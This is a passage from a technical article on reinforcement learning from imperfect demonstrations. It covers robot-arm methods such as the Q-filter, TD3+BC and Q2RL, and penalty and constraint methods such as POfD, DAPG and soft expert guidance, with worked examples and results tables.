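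Agents can also retain copied actions through practice if the cloned policy is not trained further. In *Freeze, Don't Clone*, Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) studied agents that lose access to their demonstrations when practice begins. Agents that continued cloning had only their own recent behaviour to copy, and their performance collapsed. Freezing the original clone and using a critic to choose among its proposed actions prevented the collapse. On one cube-moving task, final success was 0.85 with an immediate freeze and 0.40 with continued cloning.

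Kadkol and Wong's damage study does not include a method with a hinge loss, such as DQfD. A permanent hinge loss might have preserved the copied behaviour through the low point, but it might also have preserved the random sub-skill. The nearest evidence comes from *RLingua* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024), in which GPT-4 wrote controllers for a robot arm and the learner was trained with an imitation loss on the controllers' actions throughout practice. The learner matched or beat the controller on four of five tasks in one simulator. On the fifth, stacking cubes, it almost always failed, although the controller succeeded 44% of the time. A lasting imitation loss therefore doesn't ensure that the learner keeps its demonstrator's abilities.

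The unaided DQN lacks both the warmstarted values and the guided exploration, so its failure doesn't show how much the starting values contribute. The theory in *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (2022) suggests that guidance alone could matter a great deal. A guide policy can make exploration much faster if it visits the states that good play passes through, even if it takes the wrong actions there. Most of the damaged advice probably meets that condition.

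The damage study covers one task with five training runs per condition. Random actions are also a mild flaw, because an agent that moves at random will sometimes find the key or the box, which gives the clone some successful runs to learn values from. By contrast, the closed loops that Kadkol and Wong saw in some of the model's own policies never reach the goal, and a clone that reproduced such a loop would assign every state on it a value of zero.

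## Robot control: a cloning loss checked or outweighed by a critic

The learners in the games and gridworlds choose from a short list of actions, so one network can output a value for each. But a robot arm's action consists of several continuous numbers, such as how far to move the gripper in each direction and how far apart to hold its fingers. DQfD's hinge loss compares the recorded action with every alternative, which is impossible when there are infinitely many alternatives.

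Robot learners therefore usually train two networks: an actor π(s), which outputs a single action, and a critic Q(s, a). In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a common method of this kind, the critic minimises a TD loss with the target r + γQ(s′, π(s′)), while the actor shifts its output in whichever direction the critic rates higher. The imitation loss becomes the squared distance between the actor's output and the recorded action, so the actor minimises

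$$L = -Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda\,\lVert \pi(s) - a_E \rVert^2$$

Apart from constants, squared distance is the cross-entropy loss of a policy that adds Gaussian noise of fixed variance to its output. This loss works poorly when demonstrators disagree. If one operator moves the gripper left around a post (−1) and another moves it right (+1), the total squared distance to the two actions is smallest at 0, which sends the gripper into the post.

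Squared distance also preserves mistakes in a different way from the hinge loss. Suppose an action is a single number *a* between −1 and 1, with a true value of 1 − (a − 0.6)². The best action is 0.6, worth 1, but the demonstrator chose −0.2, worth 0.36. With accurate values, the actor settles at

$$a = \frac{0.6 - 0.2\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With λ = 1 this is 0.2, which has a value of 0.84. At the fork in the gridworld, the hinge loss either kept the learner on the wrong branch or left its choice unchanged. The squared-distance loss instead produces an action between the demonstrated one and the one with the highest value, so some of the mistake remains at any positive weight.

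### The Q-filter

In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) used this loss to train a simulated robot arm to push, slide and stack objects. They recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality. Each training batch contained 1,024 of the learner's own transitions and 128 demonstrated ones, and the critic learned from both.

Nair and colleagues gave the average squared distance a weight of 1 and the critic's value a weight of 0.001. At that ratio, the actor in the example would end at −0.199, almost exactly where the demonstrator was. The critic has more influence in their tasks than the ratio suggests, because values there can span about 50 points. Still, they state that the cloning loss alone keeps a policy from improving much on the demonstrator.

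Their remedy is the *Q-filter*, which applies the loss only where the critic rates the recorded action above the actor's own:

$$L_{BC} = \sum_i \lVert \pi(s_i) - a_i \rVert^2 \;\mathbb{1}\big[\,Q(s_i,a_i) > Q(s_i,\pi(s_i))\,\big]$$

The last factor is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the example, suppose the untrained actor outputs −0.9, which is worth −1.25. The recorded action, −0.2, is better, so the filter keeps the cloning loss and the actor improves by moving towards −0.2. Once the critic moves the actor's output slightly past −0.2, that output scores higher than the recorded action, so the cloning loss vanishes and the actor can continue to 0.6.

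Now suppose the critic is wrong. The actor outputs 0.2, which has a true value of 0.84, but the learner dropped the block the few times it tried this action, so the critic estimates its value at 0.30. The critic correctly estimates the recorded action's value at 0.36. The filter therefore keeps the demonstration, and the cloning loss pulls the actor back to −0.2.

This error can last because the learner rarely tries the better action. Nair and colleagues' learner explores by adding noise of up to 10% of the maximum action, which here covers only −0.3 to −0.1. It also takes a random action on one step in ten, but real actions have four components, so a random one rarely resembles the better choice. If the critic had instead overrated the recorded action, copying it would at least produce the experience needed to correct the estimate.

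### Stacking blocks

To stack N blocks, the arm has to pick up and place N − 1 of them, because the bottom one starts in position. Nair and colleagues used two rewards. One is given only when every block is in place, and the other, a *step reward*, rises with each block placed. In some versions, some of the practice runs start from states in the demonstrations, which is possible in a simulator.

| Blocks and reward | Q-filter method | Q-filter method with resets | Cloning alone | Cloning, then reinforcement | Reinforcement alone |
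|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, all in place | 99% | 97% | 65% | 65% | 0% |
| 3, all in place | 99% | 89% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 4, all in place | 1% | 54% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 4, step reward | 91% | 73% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 5, step reward | 49% | 50% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| 6, step reward | 4% | 32% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

The percentages are medians of each run's best success rate. They come from five runs for three blocks, two for four or five, and one for six, so the evidence for tall towers is limited.

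Cloning followed by reinforcement learning did no better than cloning alone. Nair and colleagues explain that the actor began this training with good weights but the critic didn't, so following the critic destroyed the actor's skills in the first epoch. Training the critic on stored data beforehand didn't help.

Removing the cloning loss while leaving the demonstrations in the critic's training data halved the learning speed when stacking three blocks and reduced success to zero with four. Without the loss, the four-block policy placed one additional block and then stopped, because another attempt might knock over the tower and lose the reward it already had. With the loss, the policy learned to continue stacking, even though some demonstrations included dropped blocks.

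The evidence for the filter itself is weaker. Without it, learning was slower on three blocks, but results on taller towers were mixed. Nair and colleagues suggest that the step reward makes the learner less dependent on demonstrations, so their flaws matter less. Another possibility is that the critic learns to give low values to moves that risk a collapse. It would then rate stopping above the demonstrated move, and the filter would remove correct demonstrations.

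The stacking demonstrations were also better than "suboptimal" suggests. The researchers discarded more than half of their recordings because the demonstrator had knocked the tower down when releasing a block, so the filter was never applied to the worst mistakes.

In the sliding task, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded, yet the method still learned well. *Hindsight experience replay* may explain much of this. It stores each run a second time as if its final state had been the goal, so a demonstration in which the puck misses its target still serves as an example of how to reach the place where it stopped.

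### When the filter misjudges

Bøhn, Moe and Johansen (2019), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning with Suboptimal Guidance*, identified two reasons why the filter often makes poor choices. One is that the actor is trained to choose actions the critic rates highly. Early in training, it chooses actions the critic overrates, so its action appears better than the demonstrator's when it usually isn't. The filter then rejects good guidance when the learner most needs it.

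The other reason is that robots make many decisions per second, so one action changes little. Suppose each step costs 1, γ is 0.98, and the goal is 20 steps away. The state is worth −16.6, and an action that wastes one step is worth −17.3. An error of about 4% in the critic can make the wasteful action look better.

In tests by Bøhn and colleagues, the original filter imitated rarely at first and then settled at imitating on 30% to 50% of samples, which is roughly the opposite of what a beginner needs. They instead rated the demonstrator with a separate critic, trained on the demonstrator's own runs and then frozen. This filter did much better at picking up and placing a block, where the demonstrator was a perfect hand-written controller. On pushing and sliding, both filters reached the same final performance. The frozen critic requires a demonstrator that can act on request, so a fixed set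 of recordings isn't enough.

*Improving Learning from Demonstrations by Learning from Experience* (2021) compared the Q-filter with the simpler option of reducing the imitation weight over time. Replacing the decreasing weight with the Q-filter cut the score on a simulated four-legged robot from 4,704 to 1,810, and on a two-legged one from 4,065 to 3,156. The paper attributes the drop to an unreliable critic early in training and to the filter's abrupt switching. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) uses a milder filter that drops a demonstration only when the actor's action looks better by a set tolerance. This prevents small critic errors from removing good demonstrations, but it also keeps slightly bad ones.

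### SCAPE: demonstrations with a known flaw

In *SCAPE*, Kim, Niekum and Deshpande (2021) tested the filter on demonstrations they knew to be wrong. They wanted a robot to handle fragile objects by controlling its *stiffness*, meaning how hard a joint pushes back when moved off target. Stiffness is difficult to record from a person, so they took 25 ordinary demonstrations, in which the gripper closes fully regardless of what it holds, and labelled every action with the robot's fixed built-in stiffness. These demonstrations contained useful motions but a grip that could damage fragile objects.

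The reward penalises estimated force, and a run succeeds only if the object reaches its goal unbroken. Kim, Niekum and Deshpande compared five versions on a task in which the arm picks up and moves a fragile block:

| Cloning loss | Q-filter | Imitation regulator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | No meaningful success |
| Yes | No | No | Keeps breaking the block during practice |
| Yes | No | Yes | Keeps breaking the block during practice |
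| Yes | Yes | No | Safer, but unstable and slow to converge |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Highest average success and least variation |

The *imitation regulator* switches the cloning loss from the demonstrations to the learner's own past experience once the success rate reaches a threshold, 65% on this task. The complete method reached 100% success.

This is the clearest evidence that a Q-filter can handle bad demonstrations, although the flaw was easy to detect. Excessive force lowers the reward immediately, so the critic doesn't have to learn its effect from rewards many steps later. The regulator was still necessary because the filter is all-or-nothing. When the critic rates two actions almost equally, a small change in its estimates turns the whole cloning loss on or off, and the actor oscillates.

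### TD3+BC: copying to stay where the critic is reliable

The Q-filter relies on practice to correct the critic. In *offline reinforcement learning*, the learner has only a fixed dataset with rewards and never practises. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a cloning term for this setting to TD3, an improved version of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower estimate in its targets. The actor maximises

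$$w\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - \lVert \pi(s) - a \rVert^2, \qquad w = \frac{2.5}{\text{average of } |Q(s,a)|}$$

where *a* is the recorded action. The weight *w* multiplies the critic's value, so the imitation weight corresponds to 1/w. The only other change to TD3 is to rescale each feature of the state to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The scaling rule stops the size of the rewards from deciding the balance, as it did in the fork example. If every reward is ten times larger, so is every value, and *w* falls to a tenth, which keeps the balance the same. But *w* depends on the size of the values rather than the differences between actions, so adding a constant to every reward can still change the balance. In a task that never ends, with γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every reward adds 100 to every value. If the average value was 10, *w* drops from 0.25 to 0.023, although the differences between actions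 are unchanged.

Fujimoto and Gu use the cloning term to limit *extrapolation error*, the critic's error on actions missing from the dataset. This is the continuous version of the untried-action problem in Atari. They don't justify the term by saying that the recorded actions are good.

Suppose the true value of an action a is a − a², and every recorded action is close to 0. The recorded actions are worth about 0, the best action is 0.5, which is worth 0.25, and an action of 1 is worth 0. Near 0, the value curve is almost a straight line with slope 1, so a critic trained only on the recordings may extend that line and rate an action of 1 at 1.

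An actor that follows this critic alone goes to 1 and earns no reward. With the cloning term, it settles at w/2, which is better than both the demonstrator and the actor without cloning for any *w* between 0 and 2. The critic moves the actor in the right direction but too far, and the cloning term limits the distance, so even a mediocre demonstrator is good enough.

A Q-filter would remove that protection. The critic rates the actor's action of 1 above the recorded action of 0, so the filter would switch off the cloning loss exactly where the critic is most wrong. An offline learner can't correct this error by trying the action, as an online learner would.

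### Graded demonstrations

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on D4RL, a set of standard datasets that includes recordings of three simulated walking robots at several levels of skill. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy, "medium-replay" from everything that policy experienced while learning, and "medium-expert" from a mixture of medium and expert runs. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy and 100 to an expert. These are averages over the three robots:

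| Data | Cloning alone | TD3+BC |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 | 7.5 |
| Medium | 26.0 | 74.0 |
| Medium-replay | 20.9 | 33.3 |
| Medium-expert | 56.4 | 103.7 |
| Expert | 90.9 | 107.9 |

The gains are largest when the data mixes competent behaviour with worse behaviour. The critic can use the rewards to favour the better actions, while a clone copies both. The gains behind the medium average vary widely, however. The score rose from 30.0 to 99.5 on Hopper, a one-legged robot, but only from 36.6 to 42.8 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner.

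On expert data, nearly all of the gain comes from the third robot, Walker2d, where TD3+BC scored 105.7, while cloning averaged 56.0 and varied widely between runs. Rewards can therefore help even when the demonstrations are excellent, as they did in the Torcs experiments.

Staying close to the data can hurt performance when the data come from random actions. On HalfCheetah's random dataset, TD3+BC scored 10.2, while Fisher-BRC, a more complex method that also keeps the policy near the data, scored 32.2. TD3 without the cloning term did reasonably well on some of the random datasets and failed on the others. The successes make sense because random actions cover the whole range and give the critic evidence about many alternatives. The squared-distance cloning term pulls the actor towards the average of those actions, which is not useful behaviour.

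Changing the constant from 2.5 to 2 or 3 made almost no difference, but scores on some datasets fell at 1, which favours imitation, and at 4, which favours the critic. All the offline methods that Fujimoto and Gu examined, including their own, produced policies that did well in some runs and badly in others. The average scores hide this variation, which is a problem for real robots.

TD3+BC has since become a standard baseline, according to *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to teach the basic trade-off between following the critic and staying near the data.

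### Practising on the robot after cloning

Physical practice can correct the critic, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists its drawbacks: slow interaction, resets, worn equipment and safety risks. Many recent systems therefore clone a policy first and then practise for only an hour or two. Another option is to practise inside a learned simulation, which is how *GroundedDream* (2026) raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 31% to 51%.

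Researchers disagree about whether to keep the cloning term during practice. Ayabe, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Adversarial Fine-Tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control*, pre-train simulated legged robots with TD3+BC and then drop the cloning term. Their robots practise with simulated joint faults, which may require actions far from the recorded ones, and the cloning term would block those actions. By contrast, *OGPO* (2026) found that success on simulated arm tasks fell to nearly zero without the cloning loss, and recommends a moderate weight that falls over time. The two results are compatible because the robot's response to its actions changed only in the first case.

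**Q2RL.** Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, keep the clone itself available during practice. They build a critic for it without using the original demonstrations, from the formula

$$\hat Q(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha\big[\log \pi_{BC}(a \mid s) + H(\pi_{BC}(\cdot \mid s))\big]$$

V(s) is the average reward the clone collects from state s, estimated from 30 to 100 trial runs, and H is the entropy of its policy. The formula turns the clone's probabilities into values, the reverse of the soft-value formula in NAC. For a one-dimensional action with Gaussian noise and α = 1, the value is V + 0.5 for the clone's most likely action and V − 1.5 for an action two standard deviations away.

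The formula assumes that demonstrators choose better actions more often. A mistake they make often therefore gets a high rating relative to the alternatives in the same state. But V comes from the clone's actual results, so a clone that usually fails gets low values overall, and a practised policy can overtake it.

During practice, the clone and a new policy each propose an action. A frozen critic rates the clone's proposal, a trainable one rates the new policy's, and the robot executes the proposal with the higher rating. This *Q-gate* selects which action to take, unlike the Q-filter, which selects which recorded actions to copy. Like Bøhn and colleagues' version, it uses a separate frozen critic for the demonstrator. The new policy's training also includes a cloning loss, with a weight of 0.1 on the real robot.

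Dodeja and colleagues compared Q2RL on a real arm with Imitation Bootstrapped RL (IBRL), which also chooses between two proposals but rates both with a single critic that starts from random weights. Each result covers 20 trials of the best version saved during training:

| Task | Clone | IBRL | Q2RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a peg | 70% | 95% | 100% |
| Assembling a pipe | 20% | 0% | 75% |
| Collecting parts from rearranged bins | 35% | 0% | 70% |

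The robot needed at most 2.5 hours of practice, with a person resetting the scene and signalling success. During peg insertion, the robot twice pressed hard enough to trigger a shutdown under IBRL, which never happened under Q2RL.

In the parts task, the demonstrations were good but showed a slightly different situation. The clone succeeded 95% of the time with one part in the middle of each bin, and 35% of the time with two parts in new positions. After practice, the robot typically used the clone's actions to move between bins and the new policy's actions to grasp the parts.

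Dodeja and colleagues also tested weaker clones in simulation, with initial success rates from 10% to 75%, and all of them improved. When they added random noise to a clone's actions, which breaks the assumption behind the formula, success dropped at first and then recovered. These tests varied the quality of the clone but not of the demonstrations, which were all successful runs, so they don't show what happens when demonstrators share a bad habit.

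The Q2RL paper acknowledges that keeping the cloning loss sometimes prevents perfect success. On a simulated task of fitting a square nut over a peg, Q2RL levelled off at 81% success, while IBRL, which had access to the demonstrations, reached 94%.

*FORCE* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) trains vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. It pre-trains the policy with a cloning loss plus a critic term, as in TD3+BC, then lets the policy act for a while so the critic can learn about the states the policy reaches. Full practice begins only after this stage.

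During practice, a filter decides which of the policy's own past actions to copy. Suppose the policy proposes three new actions in a stored state, and the critic rates them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, for an average of 0.5. If the stored action is rated above that average, say 0.6, the policy copies it. If it is rated below, say 0.3, the policy copies the 0.9 proposal instead. Zhang and colleagues report that success rates across simulated and real-robot tasks rose by 79 percentage points, reaching nearly 100% on several tasks, with no human corrections.

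The abstract says that the filter also covers expert data, but the method section treats every stored expert action as optimal and applies an ordinary cloning loss. FORCE therefore checks its own actions more strictly than the demonstrator's. It adds successful practice runs to the expert data, so the original demonstrations make up a shrinking share of what it copies. Those runs can still contain wasted or lucky steps, as in the direct warmstart on the key-and-door tasks.

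Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning*, argue that a critic pre-trained on poor data is worse than no pre-trained critic, because low rewards in the dataset propagate through the TD targets and make the critic underestimate what a better policy could earn. They therefore pre-train only a policy, by cloning, then add a new critic and train both briefly on the dataset before online training begins. The cloning loss stays on during online training, but its data increasingly includes the policy's own runs.

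Li and colleagues tested discarding the offline critic only in simulation. With one of the four underlying algorithms, the final success rate on five tasks with three cubes averaged 80.1% without the offline critic and 58.3% with it. Discarding the critic brought no consistent gain on tasks with 300 successful human demonstrations. Li and colleagues suggest that it helps most when the critic's estimates are badly mismatched to practice. The imitation weight may also have mattered, because a larger weight leaves any critic less influence over the policy, and they set it to 10,000 on the human data and 100 on the cube tasks with that algorithm.

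Starting without a trained critic can also make the policy much worse at first. On a set of tasks with drawers, windows and buttons, the same algorithm began practice at 84.5% success with its offline critic and 8.4% without it, although both versions eventually reached 100%.

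## Simulated walking robots: a penalty or a constraint

The robot-arm methods train a critic on stored data, so they can add demonstrations directly to that data. Policy-gradient methods, a common choice for simulated walking robots, cannot use demonstrations this way because each update needs runs from the current policy. One solution is to have the agent maximise the task reward minus a penalty for behaving unlike the demonstrator.

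If the penalty's weight is fixed, it keeps pushing the agent to imitate an imperfect demonstrator throughout training. Researchers have tried shrinking the penalty over time, or replacing it with a constraint that has no effect once the agent's behavior is close enough to the demonstrator's.

### The penalty

The penalty needs a measure of how differently two policies behave. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less:

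$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi)$$

The parcel robot starts on a full battery, with γ = 0.9. If it always charges when the battery is low, it carries at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, so the occupancy of carrying on a full battery is 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + … = 5.26. The occupancy of charging on a low battery is 4.74. The policy's expected reward is the sum of each occupancy times its reward, which is again 5.26.

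With η(π) for the expected discounted reward and D for a distance between occupancy measures, the agent maximises

$$\eta(\pi) - \lambda\, D(\rho_\pi, \rho_E)$$

where ρ_E belongs to the demonstrator. A cloning loss applies only in states that the demonstrator visited. This penalty also counts against an agent that wanders into states the demonstrator never reached, which is where clones tend to go wrong.

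Kang, Jie and Feng (2018), in *Policy Optimization with Demonstrations*, built a method of this kind, POfD, for tasks with rare rewards. They use the Jensen–Shannon divergence as the distance, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Computing it directly would require the demonstrator's policy, so they train a classifier to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's. If C(s, a) is the classifier's probability that a pair came from the agent, the agent's reward becomes

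$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda \log C(s,a)$$

A pair that the classifier attributes to the agent with probability 0.9 earns a bonus of 0.11λ, while a pair with probability 0.1, which looks like the demonstrator's, earns 2.30λ. The agent therefore gets feedback on every step, even if it has never found the task's own reward. POfD also doesn't need the demonstrations to include rewards.

Kang and colleagues assume that, early in training, the demonstrator's actions are better than the agent's by some margin. They expect the agent to copy at first and explore on its own later, yet λ stays constant. The bonus changes as the classifier is retrained, but it always favours the demonstrator's behaviour. The progress rewards in the key-and-door tasks have a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged, and the bonus doesn't have that form.

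In the POfD experiments, the permanent penalty didn't hold the agent back much. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, POfD reached 7,687 with a single demonstration that scored 1,701. An agent trained on the task's original, detailed reward scored 6,717. On a simulated humanoid, the demonstration scored 2,800 and POfD scored 9,823. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning, which uses a similar classifier but doesn't use the task reward, mostly settled at or below the demonstrator's level.

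### A demonstration term that fades

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, let the influence of the demonstrations fade instead. They trained a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom to move a ball, turn a pen, open a door and hammer in a nail. Their method, demonstration augmented policy gradient (DAPG), first clones 25 successful demonstrations per task. It then practises with the gradient

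$$g = \sum_{\text{agent's data}} \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,A(s,a) \;+ \sum_{\text{demonstrations}} \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)\,w_k$$

$$w_k = 0.1 \times 0.95^k \times \max A$$

The *advantage* A(s, a) is Q(s, a) − V(s), which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The first sum is the ordinary policy gradient. The second is the behaviour cloning gradient, with a weight that shrinks by 5% at every update k. The factor max A, the largest advantage in the agent's latest data, keeps the two sums in proportion if someone rescales the rewards.

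DAPG gives every demonstrated action the same weight, including the bad ones. A natural alternative would be to weight each action by its advantage, which is negative for a mistake, but the agent can't compute those advantages without extra runs or assumptions.

Rajeswaran and colleagues kept using the demonstrations after pre-training because different parts of them become useful at different times. The cloned policy could often pick up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. The demonstrated swing becomes useful once practice has made the grasp reliable. They gradually reduced the weight of the imitation term because the demonstrated actions are probably at least as good as the agent's early on, but would bias the gradient once the agent has caught up.

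The hand reached 90% success after 30 to 55 updates, depending on the task, or 3 to 6 hours of robot time. Reinforcement learning alone took 16 to 98 hours with a manually designed reward to guide it. When the hand reached 90% success, 0.95^k had fallen to between 0.21 and 0.06, so the demonstrations still had some influence. All the demonstrations were successful, however, so these results don't show whether their influence would fade fast enough if they were bad. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Smooth Policy Regularisation for Reinforcement Learning with Few Demonstrations*, object that DAPG follows the same schedule regardless of the quality of the demonstrations.

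### Why the penalty can move the optimum

Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, analysed what a penalty does when the demonstrator is imperfect. They define a perfect expert as a policy that maximises the expected reward η. An imperfect expert's policy is either a local optimum with a lower expected reward or not a local optimum at all. This definition applies to the policy as a whole, whereas the value gap measures a single action. They also call demonstrations imperfect if there are too few of them.

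Their theory consists of three propositions:

1. At the best policy, the distance to a perfect expert has zero slope. Under certain conditions, the distance to an imperfect expert does not.
2. With an imperfect expert, the policy that the penalty method converges to isn't always the best one for the task. Under the same conditions, it is always worse than the best.
3. Some finite tolerance d exists such that the best policy lies within a distance d of the imperfect expert.

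The first two follow from how slopes behave at a peak. If the demonstrator is optimal, the best policy has the highest possible reward and the lowest distance, zero. No policy can beat it on either measure, so it remains the best for any λ.

If the demonstrator isn't optimal, the best policy is some distance away from it. The reward is flat at its peak, so a very small step from there towards the demonstrator barely lowers the reward. The distance usually isn't flat there, so the same step noticeably reduces the penalty. For any positive λ, a small enough step therefore improves the combined objective, so the optimum shifts towards the demonstrator.

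Suppose a walking robot has a single adjustable number, its stride length x in centimetres. The reward is 100 − (x − 60)²/10, so the best stride is 60 cm and earns 100. The demonstrator uses 40 cm and earns 60. With (x − 40)²/10 as the distance, the agent maximises

$$100 - \frac{(x-60)^2}{10} - \lambda\,\frac{(x-40)^2}{10}$$

As with the squared-distance cloning loss for robot arms, the result lies between the demonstrator's choice and the best one. Here it is (60 + 40λ)/(1 + λ) cm.

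| Penalty weight λ | Stride | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 cm | 100 |
| 0.1 | 58.2 cm | 99.7 |
| 1 | 50 cm | 90 |
| 3 | 45 cm | 77.5 |

If the demonstrator had also used 60 cm, every row would read 60 cm and 100.

The propositions show that the optimum moves, but not how far. In the example, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 cuts the lost reward from 10 to 0.3. A small weight can still be useful, because the penalty is the only thing guiding an agent that hasn't yet found any reward. This may be why POfD clearly outscored its demonstrators. The argument also holds only if the reward is flat at its peak. At the gridworld's fork, the agent chose between two separate branches, and a small enough imitation weight didn't change its choice.

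### A constraint that stops acting

Jing and colleagues replace the penalty with a constraint:

$$\text{maximise } \eta(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(\rho_\pi,\rho_E) \le d$$

Within the tolerance d, the agent learns from rewards alone. If the robot's stride may differ from the demonstrator's by up to 25 cm, it can be as long as 65 cm, and the robot will settle at exactly 60 cm.

Training repeats the following steps:

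1. Run the current policy and measure its distance from the demonstrations. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares two samples directly and doesn't need a classifier.
2. If a small update can't satisfy the constraint, ignore the reward and only reduce the distance. An untrained agent usually starts this way, so the method begins with pure imitation.
3. Otherwise, make the update that most improves the reward while staying within the tolerance. A second limit keeps the new policy close to the old one, because estimates from a few demonstrations are unreliable for large steps.
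4. Loosen the tolerance slightly, from d to d(1 + ε).

With ε = 0.001, the tolerance doubles about every 693 updates. Jing and colleagues call the constraint "soft" because of this loosening.

A fading penalty also vanishes eventually, so in theory the two methods differ only in timing. Suppose the penalty weight in the stride example starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% per update, while the tolerance starts at 10 cm and grows by 5% per update. Both objectives initially favour a stride of 50 cm. After 15 updates the tolerance exceeds 20 cm, and the constrained optimum is exactly 60 cm. The penalised optimum is 53.7 cm at that point and doesn't reach 59.8 cm until update 90. The constraint removes the bias sooner, but a faster schedule for the penalty would remove most of that difference.

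### Six control tasks with one demonstration each

Jing and colleagues compared the two approaches on six simulated control tasks, four of which involve robots that walk, hop or run. They made the rewards sparse. On those four tasks, the agent earned a reward of 1 each time it moved a certain distance in a given direction. The demonstration was a single run by a partly trained agent. They ran each method five times on each task and scored the results with the original, detailed rewards.

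"Pre-training" in the table means cloning the demonstration and then running reinforcement learning without an imitation term. The methods in the two penalty columns use the same distance measure as the constraint, one with a fixed weight and the other with a decaying weight.

| Task | Demonstration | Pre-training | POfD | Penalty | Decaying penalty | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 81 | 83 | 45 | −120 | 79 | 83 |
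| Double Pendulum | 1,488 | 8,929 | 628 | 1,903 | 1,672 | 9,331 |
| Hopper | 970 | 1,356 | 32 | 1,225 | 1,220 | 2,330 |
| Walker2d | 1,844 | 2,607 | −1 | 286 | 282 | 3,484 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,110 | 3,832 | 2,802 | 1,518 | 2,593 | 4,107 |
| Ant | 1,942 | −5,377 | −69 | −3,711 | −117 | 2,646 |

The constraint has the highest average on every task, although its lead on Mountain Car is negligible. On Ant, a four-legged robot, only the constraint outscored the demonstration. Decaying the penalty helped greatly on three tasks and made little difference on the others.

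Jing and colleagues attribute the gap to misleading updates from the penalty, but the shift in the optimum can't account for most of it. The demonstrator's policy has a distance of zero, so it incurs no penalty. A policy that maximises the penalised objective must score at least as high on that objective as the demonstrator's policy, so its task reward can't be lower than the demonstrator's. In the stride example, no penalty weight moves the optimum to a reward below 60. But 12 of the 18 results for POfD and the two penalty methods are below the demonstration, so those agents probably never reached the optimum of their own objective.

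This comparison is hard to interpret because the agents trained on the sparse reward, while the table shows the original one. For Ant, the original reward is also reduced for forceful movements. An agent trained without this reduction can learn to thrash its way forward, which may explain why pre-training did so badly there. The demonstrator had trained on the original reward, so staying close to its behaviour would have kept the agent's movements gentle. The constraint may therefore have done best on Ant because it kept the agent close to the demonstrator, rather than because it let the agent depart from it.

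Pre-training came second on five of the six tasks, ahead of every penalty method. It has no lasting bias, and like the constraint method it starts with pure imitation. Jing and colleagues mention no pre-training for the penalty methods, so part of the constraint method's lead over them may come from starting with imitation. The comparison leaves out DAPG, which would have been a fairer rival because it combines cloning with a fading imitation term.

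The results for POfD also conflict with those of Kang and colleagues, who reported 7,687 on Walker2d rather than −1, and 3,652 on Hopper rather than 32. On Walker2d, both groups used one imperfect demonstration of similar quality. Differences in the penalty weight, the amount of practice or the way of making the rewards sparse could all have contributed. Since the same objective produced both the high and the low scores, the low ones don't show that a penalty must fail.

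Jing and colleagues also varied the demonstrations on HalfCheetah. With between 50 and 5,000 recorded state-action pairs, the constraint outperformed POfD and pre-training, and its lead grew with more data. They then mixed runs from the imperfect demonstrator with runs from a fully trained one. All the methods improved with better demonstrations, but the constraint remained ahead even when every run came from the fully trained agent. By the first proposition, a penalty doesn't move the optimum in that case, so the lead must come from something else, such as more stable training.

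### How large should the tolerance be?

The constraint leaves the best policy unchanged only if the tolerance is large enough to include that policy. The third proposition is that such a tolerance exists, but this is a weak guarantee. The distance between the demonstrator and the best policy is finite, so any tolerance above it is large enough, but finding that distance requires knowing the best policy.

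A tolerance that is too small acts like a permanent penalty. If the robot may differ from the demonstrator by only 10 cm, it settles at a stride of 50 cm and earns 90, as it does with a penalty weight of 1.

A very large tolerance satisfies the theory but provides no guidance. Jing and colleagues tried fixed tolerances from 1 down to 0.000001 on HalfCheetah. The large ones had almost no effect on learning, and the smallest hurt the final score. The worse the demonstrator, the larger the tolerance has to be, and the less the constraint narrows the search. A constraint also gives no direction inside its boundary, whereas a penalty keeps favouring the area around the demonstrator, where an agent that has found no reward is most likely to find some.

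A growing tolerance is meant to solve this problem by starting small and eventually allowing the best policy. Jing and colleagues report that a growing tolerance generally did better than a fixed one, and that the exact rate mattered little. But one of the rates they tried was 0.000001 per update, which increases the tolerance by only 0.1% over 1,000 updates. If that rate does as well as one a thousand times faster, the growth can't explain the improvement, and some of it may be chance variation between runs.

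### Adjusting the weight automatically

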